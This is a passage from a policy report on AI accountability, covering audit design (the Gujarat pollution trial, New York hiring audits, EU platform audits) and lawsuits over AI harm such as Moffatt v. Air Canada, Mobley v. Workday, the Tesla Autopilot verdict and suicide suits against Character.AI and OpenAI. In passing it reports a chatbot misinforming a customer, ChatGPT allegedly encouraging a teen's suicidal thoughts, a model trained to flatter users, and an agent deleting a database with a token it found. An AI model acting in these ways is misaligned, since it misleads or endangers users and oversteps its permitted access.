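- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system to measure their actual pollution. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

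Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 on this measure, against a limit of 30, so a cut of that size would leave many of them far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends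 partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they were the factories most likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory, or cut off its utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a pollution reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

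Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show that paying auditors from a common fund would work on its own. They argue it probably wouldn't, since a factory could still pick a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have colluded with the auditors.

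The reform also did little about factories that filed no audit, which made up about three in ten in both groups. Similarly, better auditors would not help in New York if the employers with the worst software never hire an auditor.

### Does the result carry over to AI?

Two of the reforms would transfer easily to AI audits. A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that developers or employers contribute to. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier developers, whose systems take months to understand. Random assignment would be harder for frontier developers because so few auditors are qualified.

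The spot checks would be difficult to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same pipe with the same kind of instrument. If the two readings often differed by a lot, someone was probably cheating or careless. An AI auditor's conclusion that a company's safeguards are adequate doesn't rest on a reading like this. A second auditor might disagree because the first was lenient, because the two chose different tests, or because they had different views of what is adequate. Paying auditors for agreement would then reward them for guessing what the second auditor would say.

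Hiring software is closer to the factory pipe, because two auditors given the same applicant records should calculate the same impact ratio. The city could therefore send someone to recalculate the ratios in a random fifth of audits. The rules would still need tightening. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city leaves it largely to the auditor how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These choices affect the results. By the city's definition no ratio can be higher than 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found higher ones in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors had compared groups with different baselines.

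When there is no agreed measurement to check an audit against, a regulator could create a known answer by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something at random and see whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A regulator could ask a developer to switch off a filter in some copies of a model, or remove an approval record from some files, and then count how many of these faults the auditor found. This would catch auditors who hadn't looked, but it would be a weaker test of whether they could find a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

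### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU already requires audits that depend heavily on judgement. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. The auditors include the accounting firm EY, which audited Google's and Meta's services, and the specialist firm Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and has produced many of the New York hiring audits.

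The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. But a platform must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or children's wellbeing, and the Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. One auditor might accept a well-documented process, while another might require proof that fewer children saw harmful material. If one platform gets a positive opinion and another a negative one, the difference may therefore be due more to the auditors than to the platforms.

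As in Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The Act bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services for a year before and after the audit, and limits the relationship to ten years. But European officials are in a better position than Illinois officials will be under that state's new AI law. A platform can redact the public version of its audit but must send the Commission the complete one. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The Commission can also run its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

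### Why some audits change behaviour

Gujarat's old system already had severe penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the factories at least once. These penalties gave factories a reason to want false reports, which they could get as long as they chose and paid the auditors. New York made nearly the opposite mistake by setting no pass mark. Employers had less need to falsify their ratios, but they also had little to fear from a poor ratio as long as nobody saw it. They could publish good results and withhold the rest.

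In the Gujarat trial, the regulator received accurate readings and was willing to act on them, and pollution fell mainly where it was most likely to act. Accurate audits of AI would probably have a similarly limited effect, because companies would fix the faults that could lose them a licence or bring a large fine and leave many others alone. Lawmakers who want audits to reduce smaller harms would have to attach consequences to those harms too.

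On this evidence, the Illinois audits due from 2028 are weakly designed, because the company will choose and pay its auditor and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. There are too few frontier developers to measure how much this matters with a trial like Gujarat's, but New York City has enough employers for one. The city could assign auditors to a random half of the employers that use hiring software, recalculate some of their ratios from the original records, and compare how the two groups treat applicants a year later.

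## Court cases: what lawsuits over AI harm have established

Lawsuits can compensate people and also bring out facts that audits and incident reports miss. The students who searched employers' websites in New York had no way to find out who was using hiring software, but a judge can order a company to disclose whether it does. Few lawsuits over AI harm have got that far. By December 2026, courts had decided more about which companies people can sue than about whether those companies did anything wrong.

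### Does a company answer for its chatbot?

The travel insurer's dispute with its customer resembles a real one between Air Canada and Jake Moffatt. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of buying their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but offered only a C$200 coupon.

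Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in compensation and the rest in interest and fees.

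Moffatt's claim was negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada had been careless. Rivers found that it had, although he had no evidence of how the airline built or tested the chatbot. If other courts did the same, deployers would be close to strictly liable for wrong answers. But Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms it relied on in its defence. A deployer that presented good test results might do better. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley thought it analysed the problem only superficially (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

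The insurer's customer would also have to show that the wrong answer cost her something. Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without a wrong answer. On that basis, she could recover her dental bill if she would otherwise have waited to be treated at home, but not if she would have needed the treatment abroad anyway.

### Can a vendor be liable alongside its customer?

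Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled.

Workday replied that it only sold software and that the laws Mobley relied on apply to employers. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed over part of the hiring decision to it. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't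 liable in that case because the employer makes the decision itself. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin also pointed out that if vendors weren't liable, applicants could have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination. A vendor might secretly design a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers who used it without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally.

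The judge dismissed the claim that Workday itself had intentionally discriminated, because Mobley had alleged no facts to support it. She let him pursue the claim that its tools had a "disparate impact", meaning that they put some groups at a disadvantage regardless of intent.

One objection to Lin's reasoning is that an agent normally works under someone's control, and employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. This is plausible, but customers have those rights over almost any software, so courts will have to rely mainly on Lin's distinction between tools that take part in a decision and tools that only carry it out. A tool that ranks 500 applicants for a recruiter who reads the first 20 could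 be hard to classify.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software can penalise disabled people for signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, 2026, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*).

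The case has also continued after losing the federal government's support, as private lawsuits can. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley early on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The commission later deleted its guidance on AI hiring tools, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory.

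The applicants now have to prove their case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse several larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data from the case doesn't include it. Applicants also reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

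The comparison between the two groups of employers is weaker than it sounds. If employers that use a feature interviewed 5% of younger applicants and 3% of older ones, the impact ratio would be 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold, but at least 95% of applicants in each age group would still report being rejected or hearing nothing. Someone would have to compare interview rates by age with the feature on and off to find out whether the software made a difference.

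### How do courts split blame between a driver and a carmaker?

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

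Tesla said that it instructs drivers in its manuals to be ready to take over at all times. According to Fortune (2025), the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for. They also said that the system had detected the SUV but hadn't warned the driver.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

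The verdict suggests that a user's carelessness may not excuse a developer, even one that warned the user. If a jury took the same approach to the deleted PocketOS database, it could divide the blame between PocketOS, which left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the companies that supplied the agent and the cloud storage.

A verdict gives other companies little guidance on what to change. Jurors don't publish detailed reasons, so nobody knows whether Tesla would have won if it had limited Autopilot to suitable roads, added a warning or chosen a more modest name. A regulator could settle these questions in advance by issuing a rule.

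Trial judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when several business groups filed arguments supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) says the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury mainly blamed the driver.

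The appeals court's ruling on Tesla's punitive damages will also matter for Weil's proposal to deter catastrophes, which depends on punitive damages that are a far higher multiple of compensation. Tesla's are less than five times its share of the compensation. If the court finds even that excessive, Weil's proposal would have little chance without new legislation.

### Is a chatbot a product?

US product liability law developed around physical goods, so people who sue over a chatbot's defects first have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product. They also have to show that it caused the harm, which is especially difficult after a suicide.

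Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. She also sued its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026).

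In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply, because a chatbot's design shapes what it says. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but an affectionate reply to a lonely teenager could be design, expression or both.

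No higher court reviewed the point, because the parties settled. A court filing on 7 January 2026 announced the agreement, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The parties did not disclose the terms.

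Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability. They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

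OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*). A jury could see those messages as evidence that a safeguard worked repeatedly, or as evidence that the software kept detecting signs of danger, which would raise the question of why OpenAI hadn't designed it to do more than repeat the advice.

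A San Francisco court is handling the Raine case together with similar ones. In July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could take years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the families' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

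On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

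The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026). This partly avoids the problem of causation, because a state can usually win by proving that a company misled consumers, without proving that its product caused a particular death. The approach has worked before against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

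OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version for teenagers, with parental controls, in August.

The states may also be able to use OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 update that led its model to flatter users. In it, the company admitted training the model partly on users' approval.

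### What courts can bring to light

Before a US trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Unlike in a post-mortem, a company can't lawfully leave out relevant evidence just because it is embarrassing.

Discovery can fail to produce evidence that a company holds. The victims' lawyers in the Tesla case asked for data that the car had recorded during the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have any. An expert working for the victims later recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*). According to Electrek (2025), the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash, and the jury saw the written answers in which Tesla had denied having it. A false statement can therefore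 harm a company more in court than in a blog post, but only if someone finds out that it is false.

The victims could do that because the car contained a second copy of the data. Most AI systems run on a company's servers and leave much less data elsewhere. Users may have their own chat history, but even that can be incomplete. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit relies on her school's logs of her searches, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them.

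The Workday case has produced information that nobody had published. Chang reports that Workday disclosed its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period in dispute. In its latest filings, Workday also distinguishes employers that switched on the disputed features from those that didn't. With that kind of information, the students in New York would have known which missing audits to worry about.

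Discovery is expensive, but the families suing OpenAI can share the cost. The San Francisco court brought the first 13 ChatGPT cases together partly to organise shared discovery (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*). But the public may have to wait for much of the evidence, because judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential before a trial.

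### What court records leave out

A confidential settlement can compensate a family without making public what went wrong. Garcia's case ended before a jury could decide whether Character.AI had contributed to her son's death. Tesla, by contrast, refused to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). If it had accepted, the public might never have heard the testimony about the missing data.

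Companies have the most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, so the cases that reach a verdict may not include the worst ones. Lawmakers could let the parties keep the settlement amount secret but require them to give a regulator any evidence of a danger that still exists. Companies might then offer some families less, because they settle partly to keep such evidence secret.

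Many people never sue. Claims Journal reports that surveys have found more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, but few applicants have gone to court over them. Many applicants may not know that AI was involved, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and an obvious loss, and could go to a tribunal that charged C$125 and didn't require a lawyer.

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether the company would have broken the law. Lin's 2024 ruling on Workday's request therefore establishes that a vendor like Workday can be liable for discrimination, but it is not evidence that Workday's software discriminates.

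### Years to a verdict, months to a new model

| Case | When the harm occurred | Main result | Time from harm to result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | November 2022 | Order to pay, February 2024 | 15 months | Decided |
| Mobley | Job applications since 2017; sued in February 2023 | No ruling on whether the tools discriminate | Nearly 4 years since he sued | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |
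| Benavides | April 2019 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | Over 6 years | Appeal pending in July 2026 |
| Garcia | February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 23 months | Settled |
| Raine | April 2025 | None | 20 months so far | Pending with similar cases |
| Eight states | Various dates | None | Sued in October 2026 | Pending |

AI developers replace their models in much less time than the Key Largo case took to reach a verdict. OpenAI, for example, was testing agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and has since released GPT-6 Astra. A developer that released a new model every six months would release 12 between the crash and the verdict.

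A late verdict may concern a system that hardly anyone still uses. Tesla had greatly improved its technology since 2019, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Testing an old chatbot may be impossible unless the developer has kept the model and its settings. Courts can order companies to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is likely, but by then the developer may have replaced the version that caused the harm.

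Delay also weakens a company's incentive to take care. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat $100 million due in six years as a cost of about $56 million today, unless the court adds interest. A start-up that doubts it will exist in six years may ignore the cost altogether.

But companies sometimes make changes long before a ruling. A year before the tribunal's decision, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The timing suggests that the lawsuit or the publicity around it had some influence, although OpenAI may already have been working on the improvements.

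### Do these cases call for new laws?

Workday argued that any extension of the law to software vendors should come from Congress. Lin saw no need to wait for "a legislative fix", because Congress had already included agents in the definition of an employer. The other cases give her view some support, since they also rely on general rules that don't become obsolete when the technology changes. A tribunal applied the ordinary law of misrepresentation to a chatbot, and the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the families suing OpenAI are relying on traditional theories of product liability. Appeals courts could still disagree with the trial judges, however, and hardly any have ruled yet.

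But the right to sue is of little use to people who can't prove their case. The two claimants who won had unusually good evidence (Moffatt's screenshot and the chip from the Tesla). After nearly four years, the applicants in the Workday case are still arguing about whether Workday's AI ever scored most of them. Existing law seems to be adapting well in deciding who can be liable but poorly in how it lets victims prove it, so new rules about records would probably help more than new kinds of liability.

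Lawmakers could, for example, require hiring software to record whether it scored each application and any score it gave, and let applicants request that information. Such records would have settled Workday's main argument early, whichever side was right. Vendors could also use them to quickly defeat claims from people their tools had never assessed. The records would need strong privacy protection, especially if they included age or race so that experts could test for bias.

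The EU lets courts presume a defect or causal link in difficult cases. This approach would help victims more, but a vendor might then have to pay for rejections that its software did not influence. Reserving the presumption for companies that failed to keep the required records would be fairer.

Better records would not settle every case. OpenAI and the Raine family both rely on Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT and still disagree about why he died. Legislators could specify what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide. That would give juries a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct, but they would still have to decide whether meeting it would have saved Raine.
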